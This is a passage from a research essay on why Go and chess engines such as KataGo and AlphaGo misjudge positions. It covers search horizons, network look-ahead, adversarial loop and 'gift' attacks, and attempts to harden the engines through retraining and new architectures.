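Neither the network's priors nor its value estimates guide the search toward the correct line. Suppose KataGo is Black and considers a move elsewhere. White's correct answer is to fill one of the loop's liberties, but this looks like a wasted move, so the network gives it a low prior. The value estimates don't favor it either, because White appears to be losing whatever he plays. If each liberty-filling move has a prior of 0.05 and Black's replies are obvious, one simulation in 160,000 gets through four of these moves and one in 3.2 million gets through five. Ten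 times as much search therefore extends the line by less than one white move.

Once a simulation reaches the capture, the search quickly concentrates on that line, because White's result jumps from a loss to a win. As Black's average falls, the search tries other black moves earlier in the line, such as a threat elsewhere that White must answer. The threat doesn't save the loop, but the network again rates Black as winning, and the search has to find the capture a second time, two moves deeper. This is Berliner's negative horizon effect inside the search tree. Pelrine avoided positions with many such delaying moves because they make it hard to tell which move is decisive.

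KataGo can need a lot of search to avoid even very short traps. In six other games, White could capture the loop three moves after Black's last chance to save it, and only two of those moves were White's. If each of the two had a prior of 0.05, one simulation in 400 would reach the capture. KataGo chose a losing move in all six positions with 5,000 visits and in four of them with 100,000. With 500,000 it got five right, and the last one needed between 1 million and 2.5 million. Either the priors were far below 0.05 or finding the capture once was not enough to change KataGo's choice.

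### Traps that sampling misses

Researchers found this kind of failure in chess before AlphaGo. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, called a position a level-k trap if the player who has just moved into it loses by force within k moves, counting both players' moves. They tested UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search without priors. A minimax search, which examines every line to a fixed depth, always finds a level-k trap when it looks k + 1 moves ahead.

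UCT recognised level-3 traps but usually missed those at levels 5 and 7. In one level-5 example, it valued the losing move at −0.066, when the correct value was −1, and its own best move at −0.056. The researchers then started UCT inside the trap, so that every simulation went through it, and let it search ten times as many positions as minimax needs. Its estimates for traps at level 5 or deeper still stayed above −0.15, except in some level-7 runs where it found the win. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70% of its time on positions more than five moves deep, following lines that looked promising instead of completing the short winning line.

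Ramanujan and colleagues found shallow traps 47 moves into about 12% of grandmaster games (again counting both sides' moves). They considered such traps unlikely or even impossible in Go, where the result depends on territory over the whole board. They were probably right about ordinary games, but the cyclic adversary sets something close to a trap. A captured loop doesn't strictly meet their definition because the game continues, but losing so many stones at once has nearly the same effect.

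### A win behind three sacrifices

A small tree shows how quickly the amount of search needed grows when the right moves look bad. Black has two choices in each position, and White always has only one reply, which the diagram leaves out. The numbers are the value network's estimates for Black, between −1 and +1.

```
start
 |-- ordinary move: 0.6
 |-- sacrifice 1: looks like 0.3
      |-- ordinary move: 0.3
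      |-- sacrifice 2: looks like 0.0
           |-- ordinary move: 0.0
           |-- sacrifice 3: looks like -0.3, really +1
```

Each ordinary move has a prior of 0.9, and each sacrifice has a prior of 0.1. An ordinary move's value stays the same however often the search visits it. The exploration constant c is 1, and an untried move starts at the value shown. The search has to visit sacrifice 3 to detect that it wins.

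Each sacrifice looks 0.3 worse than the ordinary move beside it, so its exploration bonus has to make up the difference. If the search has visited a sacrifice n times and made N visits to all moves from that position, the next visit to the sacrifice requires at least

0.1 × √N / (1 + n) > 0.3, or N > (3 × (1 + n))²

For the first visit to sacrifice 3, n is 0, so the search needs more than 9 visits to moves from that position. By then it has gone through sacrifice 2 at least 10 times, counting the visit that added the position to the tree. Another visit to sacrifice 2 requires more than 33², or 1,089, visits one level up. Sacrifice 1 then has at least 1,090 visits, and another visit to it requires more than 3,273², or about 10.7 million, visits to moves from the position where the search starts.

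This calculation leaves out the ordinary moves' own bonuses. With them, the three figures rise to 24, about 6,500 and about 390 million. A program that evaluated each of the six positions in the diagram once would find the win immediately.

Small changes to the tree greatly reduce the number of simulations needed to find the win. With all priors set to 0.5, the search needs about 170 simulations instead of 390 million. With the original priors, it needs about 6,500 if the value network evaluates the position as won after sacrifice 2, and 24 if it does so after sacrifice 1.

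### The worst case in theory

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, studied a longer version of this tree. A player can stop after any number of moves, and stopping later gives a smaller reward, but playing all D moves gives the highest reward. UCT eventually settles on the best line, but the number of simulations it needs can grow like a tower of D − 1 exponentials.

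Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proofs and extended the result to the selection rule used by AlphaGo and its successors. They obtained a lower bound on the simulations needed to reach the best outcome:

T ≥ 2^(2^k), where k = D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD), rounded down

Here c is the exploration constant multiplied by the prior, which is the same for both moves. For D = 20 and c = 2, k is 8, and the bound is 2^256, or about 10^77. (The paper gives 2^2048 for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.) A search that goes through the binary tree level by level needs about a million steps.

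The bound describes a worst case in which the policy network has no preference between the two moves and the rewards are misleading at every step, whereas a Go program's priors and values are usually good. Orseau and Munos also note that a program can avoid the bound by not revisiting finished games, so they suggest a tree that never ends. For Go, the bound shows only that the selection rule itself doesn't guarantee that a program will correct a misleading evaluation within any practical search budget.

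Other search rules can do better on such trees. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) describes a method that is also slowed by misleading rewards but finds the best outcome in about the square root of the time a level-by-level search takes, ignoring a logarithmic factor. If the level-by-level search needed a million steps, this method would need on the order of a thousand. The comparison uses constructed trees, so it doesn't show that the method would play better Go.

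### When search does repair the error

Search works well when the sequence is short, its moves are plausible, and the evaluation becomes correct soon after the decisive move. Some ladders meet these conditions, including the one that a small Leela Zero network read out in xela's tests.

The early-passing attack on KataGo is an even clearer case. KataGo won only three of 250 games without search, though its network put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its final move. The evaluation was as wrong as in the cyclic games. When KataGo used 8 visits, the passing adversary won only 15% of games. This rose to 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's search, but its win rate fell to 8% when KataGo used 16 visits, and it could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 or more.

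A few visits were enough because two consecutive passes end the game, and the search then uses the actual score instead of the value network's estimate. The attack also can't push this result deeper into the tree.

Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by an older version of the cyclic adversary against KataGo with 1,600 visits and 25 wins by the finished version against KataGo with ten million visits. They counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to save its stones to the fastest possible capture, including any delaying moves KataGo actually played. The average was 6.4 moves in the first group and 8.4 in the second. The positions in the second group also offered more plausible moves, which spreads the search more thinly. The finished version had trained against much larger searches and had probably learned to prefer traps that those searches don't reach.

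## Is the cause distance from the outcome or an unfamiliar shape?

Perhaps the networks go wrong on shapes that self-play seldom produced, however close the outcome is. KataGo's estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, when almost nothing was left to foresee. The errors all look like failures to see far ahead because the outcome can be distant. A ladder can run for 53 moves, and the loop in KataGo's sample game was beyond saving 109 moves before the game ended.

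### What each explanation predicts

If distance is the cause, the error should grow steadily with the number of moves remaining. For example, a network that forecasts an outcome step by step and gets each step right 99% of the time would get every step right in 90% of ten-move sequences but only 37% of hundred-move sequences. The shape of the stones should matter little, and the network should almost never fail to predict a capture on the next move.

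If unfamiliarity is the cause, the network can be wrong one move before a capture and right a hundred moves before an ordinary ending. Game two of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol may be an example of a correct early evaluation. Hassabis said AlphaGo had been confident of winning from about the middle of the game, when professional commentators could not tell who was ahead, and Lee resigned at move 211. One win is weak evidence, because an overconfident program also wins some of its games.

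The two causes can also work together. Search can make up for a wrong evaluation if the decisive event is close, so the worst mistakes occur when the shape is unfamiliar and the event is too far away for search to reach. Separating the causes requires changing one while keeping the other constant, which the near-identical pairs that Wang and colleagues built nearly do. Breaking the loop left the liberties and the best move the same, so the capture was about as far away as before, yet the evaluation changed greatly. The reverse experiment would keep the loop and change the distance, for example by giving the same group three, six or twelve liberties.

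### Error by stage of the game

In the 2016 AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues compared the value network's estimates for positions from human expert games with the results of those games. The error was largest in the opening and fell as the game went on, as the distance explanation predicts.

However, a network that made no avoidable errors would produce a similar curve. On the scale from −1 to +1, the best estimate for an even position is 0, and its squared error is 1 whoever wins. If one side wins 95% of games from a position, the best estimate is 0.9 and the average squared error is 0.19. Early positions in human games are closer to even than late ones because both players have more time left to make mistakes. The curve therefore reflects both the network's errors and real uncertainty about the result.

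An average also hides rare, large errors. If the network gives the losing side a 99% chance of winning in one position out of a thousand, this adds only about 0.004 to the mean squared error. A network could misjudge every large loop and still have a very low average error at every stage of the game.

The paper's result on memorising human games is more relevant to familiarity. When the team trained the value network on complete human games, its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on positions from games it had not seen. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could lower its training error by recognising the game. When the team instead trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on unseen ones.

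In the first experiment, the training and test positions were equally far from the end of the game on average, but the error on unseen games was almost twice as large. A network that has memorised a game can recall its result from any move without calculating anything. But this result concerns familiarity with individual games, and a network can generalise well to new ordinary games while failing on a rare shape.

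Tian and colleagues expected ELF OpenGo to learn the endgame first, then the middle game, and finally the opening. At the start of training the network is random, so the search can choose sensibly only in the last few moves, where it reaches the end of the game and uses the actual score. Knowledge should then spread to earlier moves. They tested this by measuring how often the network's moves matched those of their earlier prototype and of professionals at three stages of the game.

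Agreement on moves 61 to 120 and on moves 121 to 180 rose at nearly the same rate. Agreement on moves 1 to 60 lagged behind, which Tian and colleagues traced to overfitting early in training. They suggest that the network quickly learns the easy situations at every stage and then concentrates on the difficult ones. If so, the difficulty of a position matters more than its distance from the end of the game.

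This is only indirect evidence about evaluation, because a network can choose the usual move and still misjudge who is winning. Go games often last more than 200 moves, so moves 121 to 180 include little of the endgame.

### A long plan made of easy moves

The clearest evidence that distance is the cause is a position that Wang and colleagues built by hand. Black has several columns of stones and can join two neighbouring columns by playing on either of the two empty points between them, so White must take both to keep them apart. Once Black has joined all his columns, they surround a large white group on the right, which he can capture to win.

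Black, who moves first, needs only one rule to win. If White plays between two columns, Black joins those two at once, and if White plays anywhere else, Black joins any other two. A beginner can follow this rule without reading out any variations. But when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the games.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that the strategy is difficult because Black must play it flawlessly over a long horizon, and a single missed answer loses the game. They compare it to cliff walking, a textbook reinforcement learning problem in which a program must walk along the edge of a cliff without stepping off. Small error rates add up quickly in such a task. If Black misses each threat with a probability of 2.5%, he loses 40% of games when he has to answer 20 threats and 12% when he has to answer five.

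In this explanation, a long plan is harder because it gives Black more chances to go wrong, although the correct answer to each threat is a single move. That differs from the horizon effect, where the program's search does not reach the event that makes its move a mistake.

The position is also unlike anything in a real game, so KataGo may simply fail to recognise that either point joins two columns. One could test this by changing the number of columns. If small errors add up, Black should rarely lose with only two or three columns to join. If KataGo doesn't recognise the pattern, Black should still lose often. Wang and colleagues give a result for only one position. The 40% may understate Black's weakness, because the copy of KataGo playing White may also miss chances to cut the columns apart.

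AlphaGo's play in game five against Lee may be another example. Commentators thought it had wasted useful possibilities in the lower right between moves 48 and 58 and let Lee take the lead. Michael Redmond speculated that it had missed a "tombstone squeeze", a technique in which a player sacrifices stones to force the opponent's stones into a clump with few liberties. Human players learn the squeeze as a pattern, but working it out from scratch requires reading a long sequence of moves.

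Redmond was guessing, and AlphaGo's win-rate estimate hardly moved during the exchange. But if he was right, the two explanations are hard to separate here. A player who knows the shape sees the result immediately, without having to read many moves ahead. How far ahead a network must read to see an outcome therefore depends partly on which patterns it has learned.

### Checking the network against proven answers

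In most Go positions nobody knows the correct result, so it is hard to tell whether a confident estimate is wrong. Life-and-death problems, where one side tries to save a group and the other to kill it, are sometimes small enough for a computer to prove the answer. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested programs of this kind on 106 problems from a dictionary by the Go grandmaster Cho Chikun. The better program solved 83 of them within five minutes each.

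The solvers combine a search with a five-block network trained on 2.5 million self-play games that used problems from another book. A strong amateur chose seven of the 83 solved problems for close analysis. In two of them, the solvers proved that a second move also saves the group, although the dictionary gives only one correct answer. In one of these two, the dictionary counts the second move as a failure because it secures less territory.

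The worst misjudgments came in problems that use *ishinoshita*, or "under the stones", a technique in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then plays on the emptied points to capture stones in return. In one problem Black can live, but in the middle of the solution the network gave White a value of 0.99, equivalent to a 99.5% chance of success. In another problem with a similar pattern, White can live by giving up three stones in the corner, but after White's correct first move the network gave Black a value of 0.99.

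Distance can hardly explain the second error. In the line that Shih and colleagues show, White needs only three more moves of his own to reach a position with two equally good ways to live. They report no comparable misjudgment in another problem, whose solution contains a line of at least 19 moves that experienced players don't find especially difficult. The solvers' search eventually corrected both errors. In the second problem, Black's value fell from 0.99 to −0.95. The solver needed 251,137 positions to prove that answer without a table of reusable patterns, and 22,992 with the table.

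A third problem fits the distance explanation better. The network's estimates were inaccurate for the first two moves of the solution and correct from the third move on.

Shih and colleagues suggest that the network may have misjudged the *ishinoshita* positions because such patterns were too rare in its training data. They did not count how often the patterns occurred, and they report the network's values for only a few positions in the seven problems. The network is also far smaller than those of the top Go programs. The 23 unsolved problems may contain worse errors, or errors of a different kind.

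### How far ahead one pass through a network looks

The most detailed measurements of look-ahead inside a game-playing network come from studies of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's design. Its policy network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares at every layer, so researchers can examine what information it keeps about a particular square. These studies count each player's move separately, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

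In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves without search and a weaker network does not. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the third move of the winning line from only some of the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time.

The network also uses this information. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a slightly altered position and copied the numbers for one square into its calculation for the original position. When they did this at layer 10 for the square where the third move lands, the probability of the correct first move dropped sharply, for example from 50% to 13%. Doing the same for most other squares had much less effect.

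Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe's accuracy dropped for moves further ahead. For the seventh move it was low, though still better than a probe on a network with random weights, and Cruz concludes that this move is near the network's limit.

This decline fits the distance explanation, but shape mattered even at the same distance. In some puzzles, the opponent answers each of the player's first two moves by moving to the square where it landed, and the fifth move goes to a new square. Information about the fifth move strongly affected the network's choice in these puzzles, but had hardly any effect in puzzles where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

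Seven moves is much shorter than a 53-move ladder, but a network can judge a ladder by checking the diagonal instead of representing every move. Seven moves is also about the length of the loop traps, which ended an average of 6.4 or 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape. The comparison is loose because KataGo's network is convolutional and plays a different game. The studies by Jenner and colleagues and by Cruz also focus on puzzles that the network they tested solves, so they show how far it can look ahead but not how often it does.

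A network can even find the right move internally and then choose a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move the chess network would play if its calculation stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. The network still represented later moves of the solution, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Nearly a quarter of the 8,648 puzzles were checkmates in two, which are well within the network's range.

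In 87% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They adjusted the numbers in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

They also ran the search that produces Leela's training data on these positions. On average it gave 93% of its visits to the correct move, so training on the positions would have pushed the network towards the right answer. They conclude that the positions "most likely never occurred in training". The error thus came from applying a pattern that works in ordinary games to positions where it fails, which resembles Wu's explanation of the loops. But the chess program's value estimates favoured the correct move in 97% of the puzzles, whereas KataGo's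 value network was wrong about the loops.

### Sorting the failures

The first section described three limits on a program's foresight: how deep the search goes, how much a network can calculate in one pass, and which positions self-play has produced. The table gives the limit that best fits each failure. The distances are approximate and count both players' moves.

| Failure | Moves to the decisive event | Limit that best fits |
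|---|---|---|
| Network misreads a long ladder | Up to 53 | Calculation in one pass, which the network has not learned to do reliably |
| Search relies on a ladder that starts late in a variation | Up to 53, plus the moves before it | Search depth |
| AlphaGo answers the wedge at K10 | Unknown | Training, search depth or both |
| AlphaGo plays useless threats after move 87 | 1 | None of the three; averaging over replies is one possible cause |
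| KataGo passes too early | 1 | Training; a little search repairs it |
| KataGo rates a loop as safe just before its capture | 1 | Training |
| KataGo misses its last chance to save a loop | About 6 to 8 on average | Training, then search depth |
| Small network misjudges *ishinoshita* | Fewer than 10 in one problem | Training |
| KataGo fails to join the columns | Unknown | Training, or errors adding up over a long plan |

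Distance is most plausible as the cause in ladders, because they are common in Go and their basic shape is familiar. Even there, distance is not a hard limit, since Leela Zero networks with enough layers to reach the distant stone still failed to account for it.

Gaps in KataGo's training fit its errors on loops much better than distance from the outcome does. A lack of layers in its network is an unlikely cause, because the estimates of the adversary's much smaller network changed gradually instead of collapsing. This comparison is not conclusive, because the adversary trained on games against KataGo and may have learned that KataGo usually loses from such positions without learning to judge the groups themselves. The distance to the capture determines how much search KataGo needs to discover the error.

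Some opening mistakes also fit the training explanation, even though they happen very far from the end of the game. Wang and colleagues mention the Flying Dagger, a family of complicated corner sequences in which a player needs certain unusual moves to avoid falling behind. Programs missed those moves, and KataGo's developer dealt with this by adding many of the variations to its training. Other programs still play some of them badly.

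Unfamiliarity alone does not always lead to a gross error. Self-play rarely produces mirror Go, in which one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. Even a program with no special defence has many chances to find a generally good move that also breaks the symmetry, so copying wins only occasionally. The loops are more dangerous because KataGo evaluates them with high confidence and gets them wrong.

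## Can retraining or redesign remove these blind spots?

More self-play removed the delusions that the AlphaGo team knew about. It was unlikely to remove KataGo's blind spot for large loops, because KataGo hardly ever builds them when it plays itself. From December 2022, about 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training run therefore started from hand-written positions that imitated the cyclic adversary's strategy. Go players online found other kinds of loop, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added these.

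In a training game that starts with the loop already on the board, KataGo plays both sides. The network first learns to judge positions close enough to the capture for the search to reach it, and the correction then spreads to earlier positions.

After two months, Wu wrote in the discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that the network's priors and values had changed dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving. But Wu, posting as lightvector in the Life in 19x19 forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, wrote that a new 60-block network had improved mostly in positions close to the capture. He thought it was probably still "quite exploitable" by a player who made the loss inevitable much earlier.

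The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps, but eventually it stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training, this time against the KataGo network of May 2023. After about 50% more training, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move and 17.5% when KataGo used 100,000. The defence had clearly helped, since the original adversary had won 72% of games against the undefended network even at ten million visits. FAR AI calls the defence partially successful and contrasts the loops with the early-passing attack, which was much easier to stop.

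### Three defences and their attackers

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three ways to make a Go program harder to exploit. They attacked later KataGo networks that had trained on the hand-written positions, trained their own network through nine rounds of attack and defence, and replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer.

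"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" judges each defence by three standards. A defended program should not make game-losing mistakes that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. Training an adversary to beat it should take a lot of computation. Extra search should let it overcome an attack about as quickly as extra search lets it beat a copy of itself.

The attacks used Wang and colleagues' training method. The frozen opponent began with very few visits, and the researchers usually doubled its visit budget once the adversary was winning 75% of games, or 90% at higher budgets. Games against a deeply searching opponent are slow, so most of this training stopped at 512 visits. The results at 4,096 and 65,536 visits therefore show whether an attack still works against much deeper searches than it faced in training.

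The table lists the main results. The adversary always used 600 visits. The last column compares the computation used to train the adversary, including the older adversary it started from, with the computation used to train the network it attacked.

| Network under attack | Attack | Network's visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's share of training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
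| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, fixed inner shape | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger loop | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger loop | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
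| After nine rounds | Cyclic, many stones in atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, opening passes | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All the defended KataGo networks were far stronger than people in ordinary play. The researchers estimate that the December 2023 network needs only 64 visits to be superhuman.

### The gift attack

To find an attack that did not rely on loops, the researchers started one adversary from an early version of Wang and colleagues' program that had not yet learned to use them. At one stage it learned to prolong ko fights until games reached the 900-move limit, when the training program scored the unfinished board. The researchers first counted these games as losses for the adversary, which reduced their share from 59% to 22%, and then penalised them more heavily than losses, which eliminated them.

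The adversary ended up using a trick based on a repetition rule. The diagram shows a simplified example in the bottom left corner, where X marks the adversary's black stones and O marks KataGo's white stones. The two black stones belong to a larger group that is dead.

```
     A B C D
 2   X X O O
 1   . O . O
```

White's stone at B1 is safe because White can connect at C1 if Black plays A1. KataGo, playing White, instead plays A1, which leaves two white stones with a single liberty at C1. Black captures both by playing there.

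Black's new stone at C1 is now in atari, and White would like to capture it by playing B1. Go players call this exchange "sending two, returning one". But the recapture would restore the board to its position before White played A1, and the positional superko rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. White has to play somewhere else first, and Black then connects at B1. That gives the black group an eye at A1, which can be enough to bring the dead group back to life.

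The mistake is odd, because KataGo trained with superko rules and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. The gift would not help White even without superko, since taking back one stone only restores the earlier position. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged these positions, although the adversary beat only some recent networks.

In this attack, the loss is always a few moves away, and search finds it. The attack's win rate falls steeply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine, also on this team, reproduced the trick by hand against KataGo without search, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. The researchers suggest that KataGo has to rate the gift highly enough to play it, but not search it closely enough to find the reply. In a cyclic attack, by contrast, the attacker can move the decisive moment further from the capture.

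### Patching one attack at a time

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and a new cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May network. They started from the program that Wang's team had retrained in 2023 and trained it for 293 more days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, about 0.7% of the computing used to train KataGo. The new adversary builds larger, oblong loops. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training to save computing time.

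The patches did make KataGo harder to beat. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December network had converged on one shape for the stones inside the loop, perhaps because most other shapes no longer worked. But KataGo had evidently not learned a general rule for loops. A person can treat a larger loop with different stones inside it as the same problem and defend the same way, by capturing the inner group while that is still possible. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could make the correct defensive decisions virtually every time.

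People can carry out these attacks too. Pelrine had no computer assistance during his games. He beat the December 2023 network with a large loop on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits a move. The attack with the fixed inner shape was much harder to copy and took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. His winning game ended with a threat that also had another natural purpose, which may have kept KataGo from examining the danger to its loop.

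### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence used a small number of positions chosen by people. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process and use far more attacking games. They began with the undefended KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the network until its results against the current adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved network. When training the network, they used games against the adversary for 18% of the games and ordinary self-play for the rest, to preserve the network's general strength. The final network was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original at 4,096 visits.

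Using 256 visits, the network soon won more than 95% of games against its current adversary in every round, and it did not forget how to beat earlier adversaries. But it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played very badly apart from its one trick. It also kept losing when it used very few visits.

Over nine rounds, training the adversary took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the network to defend against it. This limited the researchers to a few rounds, and some adversaries in the middle rounds stayed weak, so the network had little to learn from them.

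The adversaries kept using loops but varied what was inside them. One formed a small living group, the next a very large one, and later ones used groups with one to three kos. The ninth settled on four stones in a diamond. These changes don't make the position much harder for a person, but each one beat a network that had learned to handle the previous ones.

The ninth adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. Despite their different defences, both networks were still vulnerable to the same strategy.

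The ninth adversary had trained alongside the defence from the beginning, an advantage that an outside attacker would lack. To test the network against outside attackers, the researchers trained two more adversaries without access to the networks from the earlier rounds.

The first adversary gets the network to form a long, thin loop that contains several bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-point gap. The opponent cannot cut it, because if he plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays on the other. The adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari and finally threatens to cut one of the joints. The network completes the joint, which fills the loop's last spare liberty, and the adversary can capture everything on the next move. The network should have captured one of the adversary's stones instead. This failure closely resembles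 KataGo's older trouble with very large groups, and the adversary started from the early version of Wang and colleagues' program that had exploited that weakness.

The second new adversary passes for its first few moves and then builds a loop. Both new adversaries did well at 512 visits but won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits. This suggests that nine rounds of training protected a deeply searching program against an attacker that started late and had a limited budget. The researchers are cautious about that conclusion because an adversary's progress in training is hard to predict. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against deep search.

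### What the transformer rules out

In the 2023 discussion, Wu was more than 70% confident that the error came mainly from the combination of convolution and the scarcity of loops in the training data. If the error required convolution, replacing convolution would remove it.

Tseng and colleagues tested a redesign by training a 16-layer vision transformer on its own self-play games, following KataGo's training method. The transformer was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker with the same amount of computation. At 65,536 visits it played at about the level of a top professional, and it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the third after misplaying the Flying Dagger, probably because the researchers did not have the positions that Wu had used to correct the same error in KataGo.

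At 512 visits, the transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original cyclic adversary, which had never played against it. Once the adversary was retrained, it won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits with a cyclic attack, and found it the easiest of these attacks to carry out.

The researchers also built a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black is winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. The board is small, and a transformer does not need many layers to connect distant points anyway, so limited reach is a poor explanation for this error. With 2,048 visits, the program evaluated the original position correctly.

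The weakness does not depend on convolution, but architecture may still matter. In the same training setup, a convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust. The researchers also don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would learn to handle loops. In total, training the adversary took 4.7 times as much computation as training the transformer, although most of that went into the earlier adversary it started from.

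Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, since it seldom leads to strange positions. But the convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games had the same weakness. Large loops are rare in both human and self-play games, which supports the second half of Wu's explanation more than the first.

Still, a shortage of examples cannot be the whole problem. The network in the nine-round experiment was trained on many loops but lost to new ones. Each adversary produced many games with similar loops, and the network seems to have learned each kind without learning what loops have in common.

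### Mixing convolution and attention

Ju and colleagues combined the two designs in a network called ResTNet, which alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks so that it can work out local shapes first and then relate distant parts of the board. They trained several versions from scratch on a 9-by-9 board. A version with four convolutional and two transformer blocks won 60.8% of games against a set of small KataGo networks, compared with 54.6% for a purely convolutional version and 39.9% for a purely transformer version. All versions had the same thinking time, so the slower networks searched less.

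For the full-size board, a probe was used to compare what the mixed and the convolutional network had learned about ladders from human games. The comparison used 1,655,000 ladder positions from human games, half with a successful escape and half with a capture. Each network's weights were frozen, and only the probe was trained to predict whether the fleeing stones escape. Its output runs from −1 for a capture to 1 for an escape, and any answer between −0.5 and 0.5 counted as wrong.

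On 166,500 test positions, the probe predicted how ladders end with 59% accuracy from the convolutional network and 80% from the mixed one. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the convolutional network held little usable information about the outcome, and the mixed network held considerably more. This improvement fits the view that ladders are partly a problem of relating distant stones, but Ju and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from long ladders. Even when a probe finds this information in a network, the network may not use it to choose a move.

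They then tested the networks against the cyclic adversary. They took 24 openings from Wang and colleagues' games, all with a loop already on the board, and played 30 games from each. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its 720 games and the mixed network lost 23.9%.

Ju and colleagues tested ResTNet against the original adversary, which had trained against KataGo, and did not train a new one against ResTNet, so the result is hard to interpret as a defence. KataGo's retrained networks also beat the original adversary almost every time, before a new adversary found their weaknesses. The vision transformer lost only one game in 40 to the original adversary but more than three in four to the retrained adversary. The games had different starting positions, so the loss rates are not directly comparable, but they show that resisting an old attack reveals little about resisting the next one.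 Ju and colleagues suggest testing ResTNet with other adversarial strategies.

### The engines in 2026

KataGo is still being trained on volunteers' computers. Its developers invited people to donate processor time in the release notes for version 1.16.5, from May 2026, and by August the game-review program KaTrain was using version 1.18.1. The project introduced a larger network design in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because they would have had to adapt their software. KataGo now also supports transformer networks, which its developers describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. The vision transformer experiment gives no reason to expect that switching to transformers alone will remove the weakness.

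Apparently no one has published a test of a newly trained adversary against the networks of 2025 or 2026. KataGo may have become much more resistant through years of additional seeded games, or each new network may still be vulnerable to a new variation of the attack, as in 2023 and 2024. In late 2025, Shih and colleagues still listed KataGo's exploitability among the known imperfections of such programs, but they cited the earlier attacks.

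Wu has cautioned against treating every variation as a new weakness. In the comments on *Beyond the board*, a post about Tseng and colleagues' work, he pointed out that the attack with many stones in atari and the attack on the transformer both still target cyclic groups. He was replying to a reader who had earlier suspected that convolution was the cause and now suggested that the atari and gift attacks push the collapse too far ahead for the network to detect. That suggestion fits the gift attack fairly well, since somewhat deeper search defeats it, but Wu's description of the atari attack is simpler and explains more.

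In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. These are the most prominent recent wins by a human player, and as far as the news coverage shows, they did not depend on loops.

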